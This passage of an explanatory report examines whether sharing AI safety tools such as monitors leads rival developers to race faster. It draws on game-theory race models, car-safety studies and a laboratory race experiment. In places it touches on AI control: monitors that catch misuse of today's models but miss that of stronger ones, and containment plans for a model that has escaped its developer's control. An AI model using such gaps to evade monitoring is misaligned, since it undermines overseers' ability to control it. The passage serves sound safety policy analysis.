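Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In every round, each state decides, at the same time as the other, whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology up to its own level. If nobody wins and no disaster occurs, each state below level 3 then has a fixed chance of moving up a level. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can win without any danger.

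Below level 3, states face a safety-performance tradeoff, a choice between a more powerful version of a technology and a safer one. A state at level 2 can deploy the level 2 version, which is the best it can build, or the level 1 version, which it understands better. Stafford and colleagues call these full and partial implementation. Full implementation is more likely to cause a disaster. A state at level 1 has no older version, so it must deploy fully or wait.

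A deployment can win the race, cause a disaster or fail harmlessly. If the two states deploy different versions, the more powerful one takes effect first, and the other matters only if the first fails harmlessly. If they deploy the same version, the order is random.

The winner gets a payoff of 0 and the loser gets −e, where e is the enmity between them. A disaster gives both of them −1. Enmity is always below 1, so even bitter rivals would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

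### How an improvement can raise the total risk

One of the paper's charts shows the effect of varying the risk of disaster from full implementation, which a safety improvement would lower. Enmity is fairly low, at 0.3. One state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1, and each has a 25 percent chance per round of moving up a level. Partial implementation has a 5 percent risk of disaster. A level 1 version fails harmlessly half the time, and a level 2 version only 5 percent of the time.

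When this risk is above about 20 percent, there is a cautious equilibrium in which neither state deploys anything while one is ahead, and both deploy only the safer version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17 and 20 percent, in the safest equilibrium left, the leader deploys the safer version while the laggard waits, and both deploy fully if they become tied. Below about 17 percent, the only equilibrium is for both to deploy fully at every stage.

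With these settings, the model gives the following probabilities that the race ends in disaster. The last column uses an enmity of 0.6, at which both states deploy fully in every row.

| Full implementation risk | What the states do at an enmity of 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Wait, then deploy the safer version if tied | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 19% | Leader deploys the safer version, laggard waits, both deploy fully if tied | 9.6% | 20.3% |
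| 16% | Always deploy fully | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | Always deploy fully | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 6% | Always deploy fully | 6.4% | 6.4% |

At low enmity, an improvement that lowers the risk of full implementation from 25 to 16 percent makes a disaster more than four times as likely. In the first row, the laggard catches up before the leader reaches level 3 in three cases out of seven. The safer versions that the two then deploy lead to disaster 8.7 percent of the time, so the total risk is three sevenths of that, or 3.7 percent. In the third row, the leader deploys at once with a 16 percent risk. If its attempt fails harmlessly, the laggard deploys with the same risk, and these further attempts raise the total to 17.1 percent.

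The cautious equilibrium breaks down because a lower implementation risk can give tied states a reason to switch to the more powerful version. If both deploy the safer version, each can expect a payoff of about −0.22. A state that switches will almost certainly settle the race before its rival's deployment matters, so its expected payoff is about −0.01 minus the full implementation risk. At a risk of 25 percent, switching yields −0.26, which is worse than staying with the safer version. Lowering the risk to 19 percent raises that payoff to −0.20, so both states have reason to switch. Once both do, each can expect about −0.32, which is worse than if both had stayed with the safer version.

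This also changes what the leader does before the laggard has caught up. A tie has become more dangerous, so instead of waiting as before, the leader deploys the safer version at once, hoping to win before a tie can occur. When the full implementation risk falls below 17 percent, the laggard also prefers gambling on its only version to waiting. The leader then deploys its most powerful version, partly to forestall the laggard's attempt.

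Once states deploy fully at every stage, further improvements lower the total risk because the states have no bolder option left. When the risk of full implementation starts at 19 percent, an improvement makes disaster less likely if it brings that risk below about 9 percent. When it starts at 25 percent, the improvement would have to bring it below about 3.5 percent. That is less than the 5 percent risk of the safer version, so the states would need to make both versions safer.

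Stafford and colleagues proved that this kind of reversal can occur when the states are tied, if partial implementation is safe enough and the older version works neither too well nor too badly. For races with a leader, they relied on calculations over a wide range of settings. The pattern also held with more than two competitors, and when a disaster harmed only the state that caused it. Where several equilibria exist, they reported the safest, so real rivals who fail to coordinate could do worse.

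The reversal is so sharp partly because the model includes few versions of the technology. A state at level 2 must either keep the old version or jump to the new one, whereas a company can often make an AI system slightly stronger or release it to slightly more people. The settings are also illustrative. Gan attempts the harder task of calibrating a race to a scenario of rapid AI progress.

### Why the same tool can help bitter rivals and harm friendly ones

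At an enmity of 0.6, reducing the full implementation risk from 25 to 16 percent lowers the total risk from 26.7 to 17.1 percent. The states hate losing so much that they were already deploying their most powerful versions, so the improvement can't lead them to deploy more powerful ones. They begin to hold back only when the full implementation risk exceeds about 30 percent.

In every row of the table, total risk is at least as great at high enmity as at low enmity. But friendlier rivals start out more cautious, so they can give up more caution when the technology becomes safer, and the safety improvement must be larger to offset this.

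Stafford and colleagues therefore cautiously suggest that researchers who have made a small safety improvement to a very dangerous technology may sometimes do better to wait, and share it only when they can reduce the risk substantially. Researchers could also work on the safety of a less powerful version, to give competitors a reason to choose it over the more dangerous one. The paper's example is fully autonomous weapons, which major military powers have held back from deploying for fear of terrible mistakes. Partial progress on safety could persuade governments to deploy these weapons while substantial dangers remain.

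This advice is hard to apply to AI companies because A would have to know how dangerous B's strongest model is and whether B is holding it back for that reason. If B has already decided to release the model, waiting does no good and leaves the public without the monitor in the meantime.

A shared tool might also help the trailing developer catch up, and in this model the race can be safer when competitors are level than when one is behind. Stafford and colleagues compare the competitors to runners. Those far behind give up and those level with the leader can win honestly, but a runner who is slightly too far behind may be able to win only by cutting corners.

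The danger depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that a level 1 version settles the race, whether by winning it or by causing a disaster. If this product is no more than twice the partial implementation risk, nobody deploys before level 3 and there is no danger. If it is somewhat higher, the laggard waits until it has caught up before gambling on early deployment, so a tie is more dangerous than a gap. If it is higher still, the laggard gambles while behind, and helping it catch up reduces the risk. Stafford and colleagues proved this pattern only for some settings, and they warn against treating it as general advice to help laggards.

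### Developers that have no more performance to gain

Modeling Cooperation, a group that builds models of AI competition, worked with Trager on a web app that lets users explore a related model. The app opens with a puzzling scenario in which researchers find a cheap way to align many AI systems and tell every company and government about it, yet some years later the systems that companies deploy are as dangerous as before.

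The app plots a curve of the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises this curve, so a company could become safer at the same performance, or it could build a more powerful system and give up some of the new safety. Competition pushes companies towards the second choice. Modeling Cooperation notes that risk compensation can also occur without competition, and that it tends to be worse when accidents harm outsiders and nobody regulates the technology.

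A company can convert only so much safety into performance. Beyond a certain level, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, further performance becomes prohibitively expensive. Suppose a breakthrough cuts the chance that B's model causes an accident from 10 to 5 percent. If B can easily build a much stronger model, it may build one that brings the chance back near 10 percent. But if B has already used all the chips and data it can get, it can't build anything much stronger, and the chance stays close to 5 percent.

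Safety tools may therefore do the most good when careless companies use them. A company that ignores safety is already at the boundary, so any improvement makes its systems safer. But a fairly careful company has chosen to stay below the boundary, and may move closer to it after a small improvement. The same reasoning applies to the last rows of the earlier table.

The conclusion assumes that the boundary stays where it is. Modeling Cooperation notes that better safety could encourage researchers to develop new technologies that allow higher performance. Companies at the old boundary would then take some additional risk, though probably less than companies that had been well below it would.

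Modeling Cooperation also calls a full reversal, in which a safety improvement raises the total risk, "highly unlikely to apply in practice". In its model, a reversal requires the improvement to work at every level of performance and a particular formula to determine who wins. The first condition alone is hard for a monitor to meet, because a monitor that catches misuse of today's models may miss more sophisticated misuse of a stronger model. In that case, it gives B little reason to build the stronger model. Partial compensation requires neither condition, so it is the more realistic concern.

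### What a developer holds constant

All these calculations assume that a developer weighs safety against performance and picks its preferred combination. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when this assumption is realistic. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thinks it fits a developer that takes the dangers seriously but has to keep up with a rival. Such a developer will choose the precautions that remove the most risk relative to the performance they sacrifice.

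How much safety developer B gains from a shared tool depends largely on what B holds constant. Suppose B is willing to give up a tenth of its model's usefulness for safety. If the tool makes precautions more effective and B still gives up a tenth, the whole gain goes into safety. If B instead accepts any plan with an accident risk of up to 2 percent, it can use the whole gain to build a stronger model and end up at 2 percent again. A fixed risk limit therefore encourages risk compensation, although it also keeps the total risk from rising above the limit.

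Redwood considers it implausible that governments will regulate AI companies by capping their yearly risk of catastrophe. It expects many precautions to come from pressure by employees, outside assessors or regulators, who may disagree with safety researchers about what matters. A company under such pressure adopts the least burdensome measures that satisfy its critics. If installing A's monitor satisfies B's employees, B might drop a less visible precaution that was doing more good. Neither race model covers this case, because in both, developers respond to the actual risk.

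### What happened on the roads

The best-known evidence of risk compensation comes from car safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman studied the rules that had required seat belts and other safety devices in American cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without these devices. Peltzman concluded that the rules had not reduced deaths, because drivers had become more reckless.

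Critics soon questioned this result. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, cited studies finding that belts and safer designs had substantially reduced deaths among people in cars. Peltzman had compared trends in national death rates with economic and other trends, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the rules from other changes. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also used data over time and found some riskier driving, but the devices' protection far outweighed it.

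Peltzman later called the original study "a primitive piece of work" in Chicago Booth Review's *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, and said an undergraduate who submitted it today should redo it. He stood by the theory and said the remaining dispute was about how large the response is in particular cases.

Better data generally favoured seat belts. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and deaths across all US jurisdictions as their laws changed. They found that belts reduced deaths, though by less than the federal road safety agency had estimated, and found no significant support for risk compensation. A later replication with data up to 2019 confirmed the result, according to FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in a catalogue of replications. The replication found that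 laws letting police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths among people in cars by 5 to 9 percent.

Airbags and antilock brakes did less well than seat belts. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) used data on individual drivers and found no significant effect from either device on collisions or injuries. They suggested that drivers had used the added safety to travel faster. A shared monitor might work more like brakes than like a seat belt, because better brakes let people drive faster at the same risk, while a seat belt doesn't help them arrive sooner.

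Medicine offers a cleaner test because researchers can assign protection at random. In a trial published in 2005, Bertran Auvert and colleagues offered circumcision to half of more than 3,000 young men in Orange Farm, South Africa, and asked the other half to wait. Twenty men in the circumcision group contracted HIV, compared with 49 in the waiting group, a reduction of about 60 percent. Sexual activity increased slightly in the circumcision group, but not nearly enough to cancel the protection. But the men did not yet know that circumcision protected them, and they might have taken more risks if they had.

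### Racing drivers and a laboratory race

Racing drivers are a better comparison for AI developers than ordinary drivers or patients, because they are trying to beat their rivals. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, studied NASCAR, the American stock car series, where researchers can observe accidents much more precisely than on public roads. According to a news report on the research, Jayski's *Study* (2007), drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and accidents increased, but total injuries still fell.

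Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, found more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews after NASCAR introduced a major safety rule. The rule gave drivers more protection, but some of the added risk fell on people who had no say in how fast the cars went.

The strongest effect comes from Formula One. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* covers 1963 to 1973 and estimates that safety changes, on average, left the number of driver casualties unchanged. Drivers responded more strongly to changes that made an accident less likely to kill them. Riskier driving offset the entire safety gain, but even in this case the safety changes did not increase casualties.

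*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* also tested risk-taking, in a race that participants knew was about technology. The payoffs that illustrated the two equilibria earlier came from this experiment, which had 338 people in its main analysis. Each played a company competing with one other participant for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved the company forward one step and an unsafe choice moved it one and a half, and the company that went furthest won a prize. A winner could lose everything it had earned, and the chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent.

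After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, and 56 percent of the time when it was 60 or 90 percent. The winner's risk is the maximum multiplied by the winner's share of unsafe choices. For a winner who chose Unsafe at the average rate, lowering the maximum from 60 to 10 percent therefore cut the risk from about 33 to 6.4 percent. The risk would have fallen to 5.6 percent if behaviour had not changed, so the additional unsafe choices offset only about 3 percent of the reduction.

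Even that small response is uncertain. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing the first results, and it had a much higher share of South Africans than the 60 percent group (69 percent versus 23 percent). When they adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant. The stakes were also only a few pounds, and a disaster harmed only the winner.

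Participants paid much more attention to each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about twice as high if the rival had just made one, and players who had fallen behind were more likely to take risks. These findings come from unplanned analyses and do not prove that one player's choice caused the other's. But they suggest that a tool's effect on the relative positions of A and B could matter more than the protection it gives them.

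### How far the comparison with AI goes

Like racing drivers, AI developers gain by getting ahead of one another and endanger bystanders as well as themselves. But they differ from racing drivers in ways that could make risk compensation weaker or stronger.

A racing driver who crashes may die, while an AI company would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident. This weakens the company's reasons to be careful, but it also weakens risk compensation. If B never took harm to the public into account, a tool that reduces only that harm would not change its plans. Risk compensation should be strongest for accidents that would seriously harm B itself, such as a leak of its customers' data.

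Drivers can also adjust their speed a little at a time, whereas some decisions about AI are all or nothing. B can't take back a model once it has released it for anyone to download. A small improvement in safety could change such a decision, much as it does in the model with three levels of knowledge. Decisions about how many customers get access to a model, or how much it may do without supervision, are more like adjusting speed.

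The biggest difference may be how people learn about the danger. Data from millions of drivers and thousands of crashes show fairly clearly how well seat belts work. Nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes, so B must rely on its own estimate of how well the monitor works. Suppose the chance of an accident is 4 percent, and B believes the monitor will cut it to 1 percent when it really cuts it to 3. If B then releases a model that is twice as risky, it thinks it is accepting a 2 percent chance of an accident, but the real chance is 6 percent. A could make this mistake less likely by sharing both the monitor and the cases it missed in testing.

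## How much of a safety gain a faster race gives back

So far, researchers can only estimate from models how much of a safety gain AI companies would give back by racing faster. In Gan's model of a race among three companies, the companies put more effort into capability research when safety research becomes more productive, and the faster race cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the safety gain. This effect is called risk compensation, and its size depends on several assumptions and on the kind of tool the companies share.

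### Three companies and a prize

The race starts when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company uses 45 percent of its computing power to serve customers, 50 percent for capability research and 5 percent for safety research. With this split, the race takes 18 months. Progress accelerates because computing power doubles every six months and stronger models speed up research, so half of the capability gain and three quarters of the danger come in the last three months.

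Each month of safety research at the usual share reduces all later hazard by about a twelfth. This corresponds to a safety yield of 0.086, which means that each month of research multiplies later hazard by e^(−0.086).

If any of the three companies causes a catastrophe, all three lose their entire value. Otherwise, each keeps its ordinary business, and one also wins a prize for commercial leadership worth three times as much as that business. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the prize against a rival by e^κ, where κ measures how decisive the race is and equals 0.075. A company that finishes a year ahead of two tied rivals wins the prize 55 percent of the time, compared with one time in three if all three finish together.

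### How long a company is willing to wait

Whether the companies slow down depends on V, the value of a month. V is how much total hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards, falls if all the companies take one month longer. At the usual speed, the safety knowledge gained in an extra month lowers total hazard by 0.108, and the longer exposure to existing models raises it by 0.026, so V is about 0.082.

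In equilibrium, racing companies choose a speed at which

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The symbols on the right have these meanings:

- N is the number of companies, here 3.
- r is the discount rate, the share of its value that a company loses by finishing a month later, here 0.25 percent.
- κ is the decisiveness of the race, here 0.075 (7.5 percent) a month.
- π is the prize's share of everything the companies could win or keep, here 0.5.

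The first term is 3 × 0.25 = 0.75 percent and the second is 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 7.5 percent. Together they make 8.25 percent a month, which Gan rounds to 8.3.

The formula comes from weighing what one company loses and gains by waiting a month longer than its rivals. Discounting lowers its expected value by 0.25 percent, and a drop of about 1.7 percentage points in its chance of winning the prize lowers it by another 2.5 percent. Waiting also cuts the hazard from its own models by V, but they account for only a third of the danger, so total hazard falls by V/3. Waiting is worthwhile only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, so V must be at least 8.25 percent.

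If a common rule instead slows all three companies equally, none loses ground to a rival and the total danger falls, so another month of delay is worthwhile whenever V is at least 0.25 percent. Under the best such rule, the race lengthens to 69 months, capability research gets only 0.06 percent of computing power, and the probability of catastrophe is about 6 percent. The 4 percent figure given earlier also requires each company to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety.

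### What happens when safety research improves

Gan raises the safety yield for all three companies and compares the risk at the old speed with the risk after they have adjusted.

| Safety yield (1 = baseline) | Risk at the old speed | New share for capability research | Risk at the new speed | Part of the gain given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | none |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
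| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

Better safety research speeds up the race in every case but still leaves everyone safer. In the second row, the companies finish in about 17 months instead of 18. In the last row, they cannot speed up further because safety research takes the remaining 5 percent, and they might give back more of the safety gain if they could. The loss is smaller when measured by total hazard instead of probability, at 20 to 27 percent.

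The companies speed up because a higher yield slightly reduces V, the value of waiting. Each month of safety research then removes a larger share of the remaining hazard, but less hazard remains. At the usual speed these effects nearly cancel, and a 10 percent higher yield lowers V by only 2 percent. But V rises slowly as the companies go faster, so they have to speed up considerably to bring it back to 8.25 percent.

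The race also becomes faster when safety research gets worse. At three quarters of the baseline yield, the companies put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk is 89 percent. Raising the yield to the baseline would reduce the risk to 81 percent if they kept that share the same. Instead they cut it to 50 percent, and the risk falls to 75 percent. In this range, the companies give back none of the safety gain, and the slower race adds to it.

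In a second test, Gan requires every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety. The test is partly meant to judge what the audits in the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement of September 2026, could achieve. The companies put the remaining 75 percent into capability research, and the risk is 53.6 percent. If they had kept capability research at 50 percent, the risk would have been about 46 percent, according to the model's equations. The extra capability research therefore cancels about a quarter of the safety gain, much as in the first test.

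### Better research methods and finished tools

Gan does not model tool sharing, so treating a shared tool as an increase in safety yield is an interpretation. This interpretation fits a tool that makes everyone's safety research more productive, such as a published interpretability method or software for running safety experiments. It fits a finished monitor less well, because a monitor provides protection immediately but may not help researchers learn any faster.

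In Gan's model, a shared monitor makes the race safer, but by much less than a better research method with the same initial benefit. Suppose the monitor immediately cuts the hazard by 28 percent at every level of capability. If the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent, as it would with a 25 percent higher yield. But in Gan's equations, a proportional cut in hazard reduces V by the same proportion, so V at the old speed falls from 8.25 to about 5.9 percent. The companies cannot restore V by going faster, and they race at the 95 percent maximum. The risk then settles at about 70 percent, so they give back nearly 60 percent of the safety gain. Gan does not report this case, but it follows from the same equations.

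Real monitors are unlikely to work equally well at every capability level. A monitor that works on today's models but fails on much stronger ones does little to reduce the danger in the last three months, when most of it comes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, examines a similar problem for a single company that spends 14.5 percent of its computing power on safety. The risk is 58 percent if safety knowledge keeps its full value as models improve, but 77 percent if existing knowledge loses half its value over the whole period.

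The same paper tests what happens when safety work also advances capability. If each unit of computing power spent on safety advances capability a fifth as much as a unit spent on capability research, the risk rises only from 58.1 to 58.7 percent. This is somewhat reassuring about safety tools that also advance capability a little. But this version has only one company, so it leaves out how rivals might respond if they saw that company getting ahead.

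A shared tool could also bring another serious competitor into the race. In Gan's racing model, the risk with two companies is 53 percent, because each puts only 11 percent of its computing power into capability research. With three companies, the risk is 75 percent. If A's monitor allowed a struggling third company to compete at the frontier, the extra competition could easily add more risk than the monitor removes. This objection doesn't apply if the third company was going to compete anyway.

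### Why publishing capability findings would slow the race

Companies in Gan's model slow down if they all publish their capability findings at once, because all three then finish together and none can improve its chance of the prize by doing more research. This removes the second term of the racing formula, κ(N − 1)π.

The first term also shrinks, from Nr to r. When companies keep their findings private, a company that slows down reduces only its own third of the danger but bears the full delay. When they share findings, each company's research affects everyone's progress. If one does less, the shared danger and the shared finishing date change in the same proportion, so it weighs them as it would under a common rule. Capability research therefore gets only 0.06 percent of computing power, the same as under that rule. If speed stopped affecting the prize but findings stayed private, capability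 research would get 0.33 percent and the risk would be about 12 percent.

Publishing only safety findings would not have this effect. Each company would still keep its capability findings to itself, so finishing a month early would improve its chance of the prize as much as before. The companies would still wait only if V was at least 8.25 percent, though safety findings can change V by making models less dangerous. A developer that shares its monitor but keeps its training methods secret therefore can't rely on this result.

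Even for capability findings, the result holds only if companies publish all of them immediately. If a company releases its findings three months late, it can stay three months ahead of rivals that depend on them. With κ at 0.075, that head start multiplies its odds of beating each rival by about 1.25, which restores part of the incentive to race. Unpublished research has a similar effect.

Foreign rivals can read published findings too. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that starts six months behind the leader and gets about 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader's discoveries. In the model, halving the rate at which discoveries spread lets the leader pause for about 15 months instead of 12 without losing its lead. With the longer pause, the global risk of catastrophe falls from 29 to 18 percent. Openness that eases a race within one country could therefore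 make it harder for that country to slow down.

The same paper suggests that shared safety work would be better used as part of an agreement to pause. If both countries commit to the leader's level of safety research for as long as they comply, pausing becomes safer while racing stays as dangerous. In Gan's example, both countries then have reason to keep the agreement for about 25 months instead of about 19. A developer could similarly share a tool only with rivals that accept limits on their speed, but it would need a way to check that they kept to those limits.

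### Where the numbers come from

Most of the main inputs in Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. They include the 18-month race, the 75 percent risk and the estimate that strict safety rules would cut that risk to 40 percent. Gan assumes that such rules would work as well as a 12-month pause in capability research, and sets the productivity of safety research to match. Gan shows that if safety research were half as productive as assumed, the risk at the usual speed would be 93.5 percent.

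Company data provide a rough check on how the model divides computing power. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety during one week of 2026, which makes the model's 5 percent of all computing power plausible, if a little high. But Gan reports that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 percent of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026, well below the model's 45 percent.

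Gan also chose the speed of the race in advance, by setting κ so that companies put 50 percent of their computing power into capability research. The model is therefore no evidence that real companies race this hard. If the prize made up 25 percent of everything at stake instead of 50, and κ stayed the same, the companies would put only about 8 percent of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 49 percent.

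No value of κ produces the assumed race if the race at full speed takes less than about 13 months, which is plausible because the AI Futures Project's median forecasts for this period range from 9 to 18 months. In a shorter race the danger is more concentrated, so each extra month of exposure adds more risk and waiting is less attractive. If κ stays at 0.075 and the race takes 9 or 12 months, the companies already put the maximum of 95 percent into capability research. A better safety tool could not make them go faster, so they would give back none of the safety gain.

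The assumed race also breaks down when the risk at full speed is below about 12 percent. Surveys of AI researchers report median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for catastrophe, although not for a race at full speed. Gan gives some results for a 25 percent risk, where κ needs to be only about an eighth as high to produce the same speed. But the figures for how much of a safety gain the companies give back all come from the 75 percent case, and they could be quite different at lower risk.

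Two simplifications affect those figures in opposite directions. The model fixes the share of computing power that goes to safety, so a company that receives a good tool can't cut its own safety research in response. If real companies did that, they would give back more of the gain. The model also leaves out income from customers, so a company loses no revenue when it moves computing power from serving customers to capability research. Real companies would lose revenue, so they would probably speed up less than the model predicts.

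## When safety progress slows a race instead

In Gan's model, companies respond to better safety research by racing faster. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress can instead end a race. The faster the safety threshold rises in their model, the less companies lose by staying below it. But a tool that only makes exceeding the threshold less dangerous encourages them to race.

### A safety threshold that keeps rising

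Each firm sees what the other is doing and can change its own speed at any time, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). The safety threshold is the highest capability that current safety research and institutions can handle, and it rises at a constant speed g. Since g is less than 1, a firm that keeps racing eventually exceeds it. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard, and a disaster permanently ends the profits of both. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains in danger until the threshold catches up, because the model it has already built is still dangerous.

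Until a disaster occurs, each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more if they advance together. They discount future profits at rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm develops at full speed in every situation. Under the pacing strategy, its speed depends on where the firms are:

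- If both firms are below the threshold, they race up to it, which is safe.
- If they are level with each other on the threshold, they develop at speed g and stay on it.
- If they are level and slightly above it, they pause until it catches up.
- If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. A leader that is on the threshold or slightly above it usually holds back until its rival draws level.
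- If they are far above the threshold, they race, because the wait would be long and dangerous.

### What slowing down costs

Suppose the hazard is 0.9 everywhere above the threshold, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5. These are rates per unit of time, and the unit can be any length. If the unit is ten years, a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 22 percent and cuts its rival's by about 10 percent, and the hazard above the threshold is 9 percent a year.

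Profits grow at a rate of α − β, which is 1, if both firms race, and at half that rate if both pace. Pacing together lowers each firm's growth rate by 0.5 but removes a hazard of 0.9. A hazard reduces the expected value of future profits just as slower growth does, so both firms are better off pacing.

A firm that slows down alone does worse. Its own progress now adds only 1 to its growth rate, and its rival's progress subtracts 1, so its profit stops growing. The firm has given up 1.0 in growth to avoid a hazard of only 0.9.

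In general, pacing together costs (1 − g)(α − β) and slowing down alone costs (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh prove that these two costs are the cutoffs between three regimes:

1. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and two firms that are level on the threshold cannot keep pacing forever.
2. If the hazard is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
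3. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

When the hazard varies with the distance above the threshold, the theorem uses the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold as valuable to a firm as it is under the varying hazard.

In the example, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so a hazard of 0.9 allows both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what the firms expect of each other. If a leader on the threshold has a small lead that its rival could close in two years, racing gives it expected future profits worth 3.45 years of its current profit. If it slows down and the rival starts pacing once the firms are level, those profits are worth 3.70 years of current profit. But if the rival keeps racing after catching up, they are worth only 3.40 years, less than if the leader had raced.

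### Faster safety and lower hazard

Two kinds of safety tool now have opposite effects. One speeds up safety progress, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6. The other leaves g at 0.5 but halves the hazard above the threshold to 0.45. The table gives each firm's expected future profits, starting from the threshold, in years of current profit. The column for slowing down alone describes a leader too far ahead for its rival to catch up.

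| Change | Both race | Both pace | Leader slows down alone | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.45 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing and pacing |
| Faster safety progress | 3.45 | 4.17 | 3.57 | Pacing but not racing |
| Half the hazard | 4.08 | 4.00 | 3.33 | Racing, and pacing cannot last |
| Both changes | 4.08 | 4.17 | 3.57 | Racing and pacing |

Faster safety progress lowers the cutoffs to 0.4 and 0.8. A hazard of 0.9 is now above both, so a leader gains by slowing down even if its rival races on. The racing strategy is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader following it would keep racing. Pacing also becomes more profitable, because firms that stay on the threshold can advance faster.

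Halving the hazard leaves the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0, but 0.45 is below both. Racing is now worth slightly more to each firm than pacing, so either firm would stop pacing. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that threaten to race forever if the other stops pacing. Even this threat cannot keep both firms pacing permanently here, because racing forever is no longer worse for them than pacing forever.

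If the firms then race forever, disaster is eventually certain, because the hazard stays at 4.5 percent a year. The probability of disaster is 36 percent within ten years and 89 percent within fifty. The firms accept this risk because distant profits matter little to them and racing makes them about 2 percent better off. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits as the cost of a disaster, and note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about harm to society.

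If the firms were already racing, the lower hazard doubles the average time until a disaster, from about 11 to 22 years. But it does harm if they were pacing, because they faced no danger before and the tool has removed their reason to keep pacing. A smaller improvement that left the hazard at 0.5 or above would have kept pacing possible.

The effect of a tool that both speeds up safety progress and lowers the hazard depends on the hazard divided by 1 − g. Pacing is possible if this ratio is at least α − β, which is 1 in the example, and racing stops being an equilibrium if it is above α, which is 2. The ratio starts at 1.8. Faster safety progress alone raises it to 2.25, and halving the hazard alone lowers it to 0.9. A tool that halves the hazard must therefore also raise g to at least 0.55 to keep pacing possible.

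Fudenberg and Koh prove that the ratio never falls when safety progress gets faster and never rises when the hazard falls. But the changes in the example have such large effects partly because the hazard jumps to its full level as soon as a firm crosses the threshold. Suppose the hazard instead starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, and the effective hazard is still 0.9 before either change. Raising g to 0.6 then lowers the effective hazard to about 0.77, because racing firms move above the threshold more slowly. This is just below the new upper cutoff of 0.8, so racing remains an equilibrium. Halving the hazard lowers the effective hazard to about 0.54, and pacing remains an equilibrium too. The two tools still push in opposite directions, but neither changes which equilibria exist.

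### Which real tools do which

Fudenberg and Koh do not model tool sharing, so applying these results to real tools requires interpretation. To raise g, a tool has to keep increasing the rate at which safety researchers learn to handle more capable models, including models that nobody has built yet. A published interpretability method, software that automates safety experiments, or a shared record of how models have misbehaved might do this.

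Tools that limit the damage after something goes wrong act more like a reduction in hazard. Examples include emergency shutdown systems and plans for containing a model that has escaped its developer's control. They make it less dangerous to deploy a model that nobody fully understands, but they do not help anyone understand it sooner.

A monitor could have either effect, depending on how well it works on stronger models. If it catches half of all dangerous actions by any model, however capable, it halves the hazard above the threshold. If developers keep improving it to handle stronger models each year, g rises. But if A gives B a finished monitor that makes models safe up to a certain capability and is useless beyond it, the threshold jumps once and then keeps rising at its old speed.

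A single rise of this kind in the threshold can still end a race. With the original numbers, two equally advanced firms above the threshold will wait for it to catch up only if it is less than about 15 months behind. If it is two years behind, they race forever. A shared monitor might raise the threshold enough to cut that wait to one year. Both firms then pause if each expects the other to follow the pacing strategy. They run a risk of about 9 percent during that year and are safe afterwards. If they expect each other to race, the monitor only delays the return of the danger.

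These results suggest that sharing a tool that partly protects against any model is riskier than sharing one that fully protects against models up to a known capability. In practice, developers may find it hard to tell the two apart, because they would have to know the capability at which a monitor stops working, and many monitors probably become less reliable gradually.

### Why the models disagree

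These results conflict less with the models of risk compensation than they seem to. Stafford and colleagues study a safety improvement that is much closer to a lower hazard than to faster safety progress. In their model, as in Fudenberg and Koh's, that kind of improvement can lead rivals to take more risk.

The conflict with Gan is more serious, because Gan also studies faster safety learning but finds the opposite result. The companies in Gan's model have no safe level of capability to return to. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every level but never removes it, so better research can make waiting less valuable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, waiting eventually removes all the danger, and faster safety progress shortens the wait. Gan's model also has each company choose one research share and keep it, so companies cannot slow down in the hope that a rival will follow.

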